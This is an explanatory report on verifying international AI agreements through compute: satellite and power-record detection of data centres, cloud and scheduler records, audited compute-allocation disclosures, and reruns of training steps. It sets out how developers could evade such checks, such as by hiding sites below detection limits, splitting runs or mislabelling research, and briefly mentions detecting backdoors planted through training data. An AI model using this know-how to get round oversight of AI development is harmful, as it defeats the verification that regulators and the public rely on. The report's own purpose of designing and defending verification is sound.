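Satellite images work best when the analyst already knows where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, reported in a press release of 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone who relied on the press release would have misjudged the site's progress.

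According to the same study, images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic. A smaller data centre may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images can cost thousands of dollars each. Thermal images might help, since a busy data centre is warm. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, but the study leaves its use on data centres to future research.

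For an arms-control agreement, the important question is how small a site can be before a search is likely to miss it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten try to answer it. They start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring, and they divide the task into three problems:

- **Preventing escape.** Inspectors must make sure that monitored sites do not break the rules.
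- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip must go to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Someone must find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten then consider how each problem changes as a violation requires less compute. Monitoring known sites becomes more expensive because there are more of them, but it still works. Inspectors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut a site's power. Tracking new chips is also still possible. Even if secret chip factories eventually became feasible, they would still be larger than the data centres a Verifier would have to find by then.

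Detecting hidden sites is different. As sites shrink, they look more like ordinary buildings, and the number of ordinary buildings that resemble them grows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes, using about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How well the site stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Clearly, and it is difficult to conceal |
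| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Well, because small buildings rarely have them |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Poorly, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Hardly at all; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

The largest change in cooling equipment comes between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but has a cooling tower, which is normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. Cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a 1-megawatt site uses air-cooled chillers. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only the sort of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial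 buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, and expect detection to become sharply less reliable below that. Their main empirical evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

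The classifier's four misses, the largest of them 3.2 megawatts, are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts it begins to fail. In a national search of a million buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would also produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence. They also warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open sources. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

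The detection limit is also more stable when measured in megawatts than in chips, because satellites detect cooling equipment and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. A 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. Unless detection improves, more compute will fit below the limit as chips become more efficient.

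All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment raises the limit, so a Verifier cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that the uncertainty is large. Their rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster is not much more than a million chips, because about that many probably cannot be traced to an owner.

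Other evidence can help with large sites. Thousands of people may help build a gigawatt data centre, and any of them might reveal its existence. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider building permits, sales records and whistleblowers, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a whole country.

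Some proposed agreements would need much finer detection than this. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, one would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Two others would require licences at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Satellite monitoring could not enforce any of these limits. Even a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under ten months at the speed assumed earlier.

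For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheat could split a large run among clusters below the detection limit, of say 5,000 chips each. Chip tracking has its own gaps, as the smuggling cases show, but it does not depend on the size of the building.

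### What electricity records add

A utility's records show how much power a customer uses and when. Most shops and offices use much more by day than at night, while a data centre's load stays high and fairly flat around the clock. A meter also measures how much power the site actually used, which a photograph cannot show. The site's capacity has to be estimated from that figure. Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site that averages 70 megawatts could have a capacity of about 88 to 117 megawatts.

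A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load alone does not show that the site is used for AI. Cryptocurrency mines also run computers day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which identified 137 mines in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses can have similar loads. Many data centres have nothing to do with AI either. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and its authors thought this was probably too low.

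At 10 megawatts, an inspector with access to utility records could probably check every customer on the list. At 1 megawatt, the list would also include hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of about that size, so the load no longer helps to identify data centres.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with images, because a site that passes one check may fail the other. If a plain warehouse draws 10 megawatts day and night, an inspector has good reason to visit it. The two sources can also correct each other's figures. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, two of the substations looked about the same size in satellite images. The local utility had announced a capacity of 150 megawatts for one of them, so the Federation of American Scientists' study estimated about 150 for the other.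 The utility later gave figures of 142 megawatts for the first and 150 for the second.

Unlike satellite images, these records require the utility's cooperation. A government can order its own utilities to hand them over, but a foreign Verifier would need both an access agreement and some reason to trust the records.

On-site generation removes part of this evidence, because the utility's meter records little or no electricity while a site generates its own. The Stargate site in Abilene began with its own gas-fired power plant, with a larger grid connection to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make on-site generation normal, and then a missing utility record would no longer be suspicious.

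However, a power plant also leaves evidence. It needs fuel and, in the United States, usually an air quality permit. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks visible from above. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. It later received permission for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

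### What data centres must report in 2026

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy and water use every year. They may soon have to report more, according to *The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water* (Hale, 2026).

In September 2026 the European Commission published a rating scheme for data centres above 500 kilowatts. The scheme still had to pass a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council, and the first labels should appear in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027 (Nordqvist, *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation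 on minimum standards*, 2026).

The United States has so far relied on voluntary surveys at the national level. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) launched pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It asked 196 companies to report on at least one data centre each. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) criticised the pilots for being voluntary and covering only a fraction of the country's sites.

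On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data centre of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the survey would start later that year. One megawatt corresponds to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. But the survey would rely on operators to declare their own sites, which the operator of a secret data centre would not do.

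Reports from utilities could help expose such a site. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, describes several new American measures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal that requires utilities in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. An affordability and jobs bill that Congress passed on 1 December would also have the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already complete each year. If both EIA measures take effect, the agency will receive figures from operators and from their utilities. A grid-connected site missing from the operators' returns could then still appear in a utility's.

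## Meters, logs and bills as evidence of how compute is used

An electricity meter can show that a known data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, an inspector needs records from inside the site. Many of these already exist, because cloud companies need them to bill customers and engineers need them to allocate chips. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that in September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. Whether this is right depends on who keeps the records and whether a rule limits the amount of compute or its purpose.

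### Who keeps which records

The job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, keeps a log that is normally the only record connecting particular chips to a particular purpose. The log lists when each job started and ended, which chips it used and who requested it. The developer usually runs the scheduler and so controls the log. Outsiders produce most of the other records, but these contain less information about purpose.

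| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | Independent if the developer rents its chips? | Independent if it owns them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Utility | Energy used, by time | Yes | Yes, unless the site generates its own power |
| Invoice for chips | Cloud company | Type of chip, number and hours | Yes | No such invoice |
| Power and network readings inside the cluster | Whoever operates the cluster | How hard the machines worked | Yes | No |
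| Job scheduler log | Usually the developer | Which job ran on which chips, and for whom | No | No |
| Financial accounts | Developer, with an outside auditor | Money spent | Partly | Partly |

Outside records are useful because the developer's log can be checked against them. Suppose a developer declares the 69 million GPU-hours of the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, plus 20 per cent for cooling and other overhead, the site should have used about 108 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the meter shows 140 gigawatt-hours, the unexplained 32 would be enough for about 20 million more GPU-hours. The check is coarse, since an error of 10 per cent in the power per chip could hide about 7 million GPU-hours. It also can't detect whether the developer used the declared hours for an undeclared purpose.

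A company's accounts can give a rough idea of what its compute is used for. Epoch AI used figures from The Information to divide Anthropic's 2025 compute spending between training and inference. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models. It had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 per cent, so the direct cost of serving customers was 60 per cent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, which is Epoch's estimate of inference spending. Training therefore took about 60 per cent of the $6.8 billion total.

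An auditor could compare a ratio like this with the split of GPU-hours that a company declares. The two need not match exactly, because some chips cost more per hour than others and these figures were projections made shortly before the end of the year. But a company that declared 20 per cent for research while its accounts implied 60 would need to explain the difference.

### Renting chips and owning them

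Like TSMC and its buyers, a cloud company and its customer have opposite interests in how much use is counted, so an invoice that both have accepted is good evidence of use. The sums are large enough for both to care about the count. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

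OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their chips, so such invoices exist for much of their compute. A company that trains models on its own chips, as Google and Meta do, receives none. One department may charge another for GPU-hours, but the same company writes both sides of the entry. An inspector can still learn from the seller how many chips the company bought, and from the utility how much electricity they used, but no outsider's record shows how the company divided the hours between research and customers. The company's accounts are also less useful than a renter's, because it pays for its chips at the start, spreads the cost over several years, and bears the same cost whether the chips train models or serve customers. It has to decide how much of that cost to assign to research.

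A cloud company's records are not always fully independent of the AI developer that rents its compute. Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft has one with OpenAI, so a cloud company may profit when its customer's models succeed. An auditor would therefore want to see bank payments and electricity bills as well as the invoice.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments already require banks to watch for money laundering by identifying their customers, keeping records and stopping suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that companies that supply compute do similar work for AI regulators by protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers, verifying what those customers report, and cutting off the ones that break the rules. A handful of companies supply most large-scale compute, so an AI regulator would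 deal with far fewer firms than a bank regulator does.

The proposal would also cover companies that supply compute only to themselves. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid the rules by calling its own AI laboratory an internal user rather than a customer. However, a company that uses its own compute would still be reporting on itself.

Much of the information is already there. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of others:

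| Information | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
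| Code and training data | No, by design | – |

The amount of compute is thus the hardest thing for a customer to falsify. Identity is one of the easiest, because a smuggler or a sanctioned company can rent through a front. Banks apply enhanced due diligence to their riskiest customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report and finding out who ultimately owns the firm. So few customers want enough chips to train a leading model that cloud companies could afford to check them the same way.

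In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 had called for these checks, but the department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. The revocation of the order also ended its requirement to report large training runs, and cloud companies could have helped to verify those reports. The defence bill now before Congress would use export controls instead, through licences for remote access. A cloud company would find it hard to comply with them without identifying its customers.

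#### Guessing what a customer is doing

A provider can roughly classify workloads from billing records alone. A customer who rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed a run of 10^26 operations at the speed assumed earlier, but one who rents 1,000 for the same period could not. The provider can therefore rule out nearly all its customers and question the rest.

Technical readings can further narrow down what a cluster is being used for. A typical large pretraining run in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a nearly constant rate. The chips exchanged data in regular patterns, and little traffic passed between the cluster and the internet. Serving customers produces different readings, because requests arrive from outside and their number changes during the day.

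In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers trained on readings from more than 3,000 workloads at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on different computing tasks, in some cases from power consumption alone. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of machines, and no customer was trying to disguise a workload.

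Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs that customers must report. A classifier that errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so about seven in ten flags would be false. Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up on unclear cases, so that no one is reported to the regulator on the classifier's result alone.

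Changes in training since 2024 have probably made it harder to tell how a cluster is being used. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, so much of the chips' work is inference. The cluster may therefore look more like one serving customers than one doing pretraining. Customers can also split their work across several cloud companies, so a regulator would need reports in a common format to add up their total use. Cloud records also won't reveal models small enough to train on ordinary equipment, a limit noted in the *AI Governance Day* material from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency.

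### From a log to an audited disclosure

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, which supporters call "pacing" the frontier. His proposal gave compute records a more ambitious purpose, because a company that promises to slow down must be able to show its rivals that it has.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for checking how companies use compute. Every leading AI company would publish how it divides its compute and let an outside auditor check the figures. Once the figures are reliable, companies could agree to move compute away from research that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting such research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly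 improve their successors. They doubt a year would be enough, and would use it to prepare stricter rules.

#### Logging and classification

The company would record every workload in one database, with the GPU-hours, type of chip and time. The entry for a research job would also include its owner's name, its code and its datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify the agent and list any further jobs that followed. This would let an auditor trace a chain of automated experiments back to its source. For inference, the company would record which model ran, how many tokens (fragments of text) it processed, which account made the request, and whether the output went back into training.

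The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were in reserve or not yet in service. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
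|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen add the 2 per cent in the second row to capabilities research, for a total of 66 per cent before the slowdown. After the slowdown, the company in their example keeps all its chips running but uses them to serve more customers and do more safety research, so its electricity bill might hardly change. A Verifier outside the fence could not tell whether the company had slowed its capabilities research, and would have to rely on the log.

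#### Disclosure

The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

A sample of 30 is quite good at finding widespread mislabelling. If a fraction *f* of the compute in this category really belongs to capabilities research, the probability that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is

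1 − (1 − *f*)^30

The probability is about 96 per cent for a tenth of the compute, 79 per cent for a twentieth and 45 per cent for a fiftieth. Readers still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who may be liable for the figures has good reason to check whether they are true, even if the auditor would never find out.

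#### Audit

The auditor has to check that the disclosure is correct and complete. As Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the compute she can see must match the declared allocation, and there must be no other compute. Chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills mainly help her check completeness. To check correctness, she has to examine individual jobs and needs some assurance that the log entries are genuine, which may require technical evidence from the machines.

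Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would fail against a company determined to evade a slowdown. Staff might label capabilities research as something else or use compute outside the log, perhaps without their leaders knowing. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at around 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. No company has yet tried the procedure in such conditions, and Dean and Larsen say in the blog version of the proposal that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

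An audit with a 6 per cent error could support a limit on the share of compute that goes to research, but it could not rule out a secret training run. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that declares 15 per cent for capabilities research might use 21 per cent. That is far below 66 per cent, so research would still slow down. But 6 per cent of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 is about $600 million. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, this would pay for 300 million GPU-hours, enough for more than four training runs of 10^26 operations.

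Some people would rather restrict which models a company may use internally than how it divides its compute. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking internal deployment, while Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute limits about as good or slightly better. Compute records would matter under either policy, because an auditor can't verify that nobody inside the company uses a forbidden model without knowing what all its machines are running.

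### Where counting gives way to judgement

GPU-hours are easy to count, but the example's 64 per cent also depends on what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers training, data preparation, experiments with algorithms, and the internal inference that supports them. They admit they cannot define the category precisely.

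Researchers might train a model to follow instructions more faithfully so that it doesn't ignore safety rules, but the same training would also make the model more useful for almost every task. Two honest reviewers could therefore read the same code and classify the experiment differently.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a workable definition. Limiting these activities should slow AI progress, companies should not be able to avoid the limit by renaming or rearranging their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be free to spend compute on safety and see public benefits in customers having access to the models.

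Under the proposal, reviewers would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they would ignore activities that use little compute. This puts safety researchers at a disadvantage, because any experiment of theirs that a reviewer classifies as capabilities work has to compete with the company's most profitable projects for limited compute.

The incentive to classify capabilities research as non-capabilities research also grows once a limit applies. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown raises non-capabilities research from 4 to 11 per cent of compute, while capabilities research becomes scarce and valuable. If a third of that 11 per cent were mislabelled capabilities research, the true capabilities share would be nearly 24 per cent instead of 20.

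#### Converting one chip into another

Most large developers use several kinds of chip, and an hour on one is not worth an hour on another. Suppose a company spends a million hours of chip A on research and a million hours of chip B on customers, and has no other uses. The research share depends on how much B is worth:

| Value of one hour of chip B | Research share |
|---|---|
| Half an hour of chip A | 67% |
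| One hour of chip A | 50% |
| Two hours of chip A | 33% |

No single conversion rate is correct for every purpose. A chip with fast arithmetic and little memory may be good at one kind of training but poor at serving a large model, so it would count for more if chips were rated by arithmetic speed than by how many customers they can serve. A company under a limit would prefer whichever rate makes its research chips count for the least compute. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion rates, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation with different ones. Regulators could also fix the rates in advance, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the result.

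This is a smaller problem than defining capabilities research. Engineers can measure a chip's speed and memory, and once everyone has agreed on a rate, they will calculate the same total. Even with an agreed definition of capabilities research, someone still has to read the code for each doubtful job.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, gives figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety research took 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It took 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI systems led, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

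Dean and Larsen's invented company has nearly the same proportion before its slowdown, with 4 of its 68 points of research going to non-capabilities work. But a 6 per cent share of research compute for safety does not show how much compute goes to research, which could use half of a company's chips or nine-tenths of them. A single week may also be unusual, for instance because a large training run has just begun or ended.

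The 6 per cent figure also depends on a classifier. According to Park's summary, outsiders could check the figure only if Anthropic published its category definitions and someone reran the classifier on a random sample of jobs. Rerunning it would show whether Anthropic had applied its method properly. A reviewer who thinks the method misclassifies some jobs would have to examine those jobs herself.

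#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work within the company. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the compute figures. Their access to data and systems would be comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

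METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of METR's access, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

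Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot judge most of that evidence themselves. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so someone else might have read it differently.

METR would probably report bad news. In May 2026 it published a review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised a survey about model use for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Compute logs avoid these weaknesses because nobody has to ask employees to estimate their GPU-hours.

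A company should also find it easier to publish its compute allocation than most of what METR saw. It can reveal that 64 per cent of its compute goes to capabilities research without revealing what the research has found. The 30 project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's plan are more sensitive, because the detail that makes them most useful to outsiders may also help a competitor.

### Secrecy and customers' privacy

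AI companies' logs contain secrets. Entries for research jobs could show which datasets a developer is using, which methods it is testing and how large its next model will be. Leaking this information could defeat the purpose of a slowdown by helping less cautious rivals catch up.

The usual way to protect secrets in these records is to give different people different amounts of detail. The public would see totals, and an auditor bound by confidentiality would see individual computing jobs. Heim and colleagues also distinguish keeping records from handing them over. A cloud company could store detailed records of its large customers for a fixed time and release them only in response to a warrant or another lawful request. A regulator would routinely receive only high-level figures. This protects secrets reasonably well, but rival companies have to rely on the auditor's competence and honesty.

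Records of compute use raise privacy concerns for customers, though for the companies that rent enormous clusters these concerns are mainly commercial. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people much more strictly than companies, and that their proposal would not apply to individuals or small customers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends further limits on government access to data that cloud companies hold. It says governments should ask the customer directly where they can, allow the cloud company to tell business customers about a request except in unusual cases, and submit their requests to oversight.

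Many of an AI developer's business customers have contracts that forbid it to keep the text they send to its models, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would therefore leave out those transcripts but still record the account, the model, the chips and the number of tokens. An auditor could then count the compute exactly but could not confirm that the account belonged to an ordinary customer doing ordinary work. As a possible compromise, the developer and the auditor could agree on a program that reads the text inside a secured computer and reports only whether it found AI research.

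*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the total operations used to train a model, or the division of compute between training and inference, provide little evidence about whether a developer is secretly building or running AI. This objection to publishing only totals goes too far for a limit on the share of compute used for research, because that share is what the rule restricts. It is right about a ban on a particular kind of training, since a forbidden run might change the published shares by less than a percentage point. Verifying such a ban would require evidence about individual workloads that a developer could not later replace with evidence about other workloads.

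## Checking what the chips computed

Meters and invoices can show that 32,000 H100s were busy for 90 days, but not whether they were answering customers' questions or completing a training run of 10^26 operations. To tell the two apart, a verifier needs evidence from the computation itself. She can repeat part of the declared work and compare the results, or take measurements that differ between training and inference.

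### Snapshots, training records and reruns

Many proposals for repeating declared work build on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. The plan has four steps:

1. While a chip is working, its firmware (the software built into it) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and each training step changes them.
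2. The developer keeps a training record for every large run. It contains the data, code and settings, along with copies of the model, called checkpoints, from regular points in the run.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads their snapshots. The developer has to show where in its training records each snapshot belongs.
4. The Verifier reruns short segments of the record. She starts from one checkpoint, applies the declared data and code, and sees whether she reproduces the snapshot and the next checkpoint.

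An undeclared run would leave snapshots that match none of the developer's records. The developer could invent a record to explain them, but its data and code would have to reproduce each checkpoint from the previous one when someone else ran them. If a chip was only serving customers, its snapshots should all match a finished model, because inference does not change the weights.

Once the Verifier trusts a record, she can use the model's size and the amount of data to calculate how many operations the run took, without repeating the whole run. Rerunning 1 per cent of a run of 10^26 operations takes about 690,000 GPU-hours, or 320 H100s for 90 days. Because the record contains the developer's most valuable secrets, Shavit proposes doing the reruns in a cluster that both sides trust.

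### How many chips to sample

The formula for sampling projects from a company's compute log also works for chips. If a fraction *f* of them did undeclared work and the inspector samples *n* at random, she picks at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the chips did undeclared work (*f* = 1 per cent), an inspector who sampled 300 of them (*n* = 300) would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in a thousand did undeclared work, the same sample would give her a 26 per cent chance, and she would need to sample about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 per cent.

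For a given share of chips used in a training run, the total number of chips hardly affects how many an inspector must sample. In a company with a million H100s, the 32,000 that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days are 3.2 per cent of the total, so a random sample of 92 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the company spread the run over a year, it would need only 7,900 chips, and the required sample would rise to 378. But the inspector could visit four times in that year, and sampling 95 chips per visit would give her the same chance.

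These figures assume every chip that did undeclared work has a usable snapshot. If only half of them do, the inspector has to sample 600 chips instead of 300. The developer also must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose.

The most important assumption is that the inspector's list includes every chip. If a company does all its undeclared work on unlisted chips, *f* is zero for the listed ones, and inspecting every one of them will reveal none of that work. Shavit therefore requires a directory of who owns which chips, though it would omit smuggled chips and older, untracked ones. Also, as of 2023, nobody had proved any training record format secure against forgery.

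### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so two people who honestly follow the same recipe end up with slightly different weights. As *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, an auditor who only compares outputs may therefore reject a correct computation. She could allow small differences, but then she has to decide how large a difference to accept.

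Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, which builds tools for verifying machine learning, removed the differences altogether in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the training data, then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s for about 28 days. They published the data, the code, a fingerprint of the model's state for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit.

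This precision cut the cluster's text-processing speed to about one-fifth of what it reached with standard software, and calculating the fingerprints slowed training by a further 20%. If a run of 69 million GPU-hours were slowed fivefold, it would need 276 million more, which would cost about $550 million at $2 an hour. Open-1B was also a small run. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, it took about 4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/25,000 of 10^26.

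The number of steps to check depends on what the Verifier is looking for. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of them, rerunning 300 at random would very probably catch at least one. But Donaghy and colleagues also want to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone can plant with a few pieces of data. If only one step were false, 300 reruns would have a 0.4 per cent chance of including it, so the researchers ask many volunteers to check different steps until together they have covered the whole run. A Verifier enforcing a compute threshold can check fewer steps, because a serious violation takes up a large share of the work.

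Other methods add less work for the developer. *Hawkeye* reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the developer does not have to slow its training down. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the run. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and report minimal extra work for the developer. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact reruns of all 300 steps of a fine-tuning job on a larger model, with 14 billion weights. At 5.48 seconds a step, that job lasted less than half an hour. These results suggest that reruns are workable for small jobs, but none involved a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

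#### Reruns of inference

A company that says its chips were serving customers should be able to produce the outputs, and a Verifier can check a sample of them. Rounding complicates this check too. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers.

*DiFR* limits this variation by having the provider and the Verifier agree on a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Nearly every token is then predictable, so frequent mismatches suggest that the provider ran a different computation. In tests, the method detected when a provider had stored the model's weights at lower precision to save money. Given 300 tokens each of honest and altered output, it would rank the altered output as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000.

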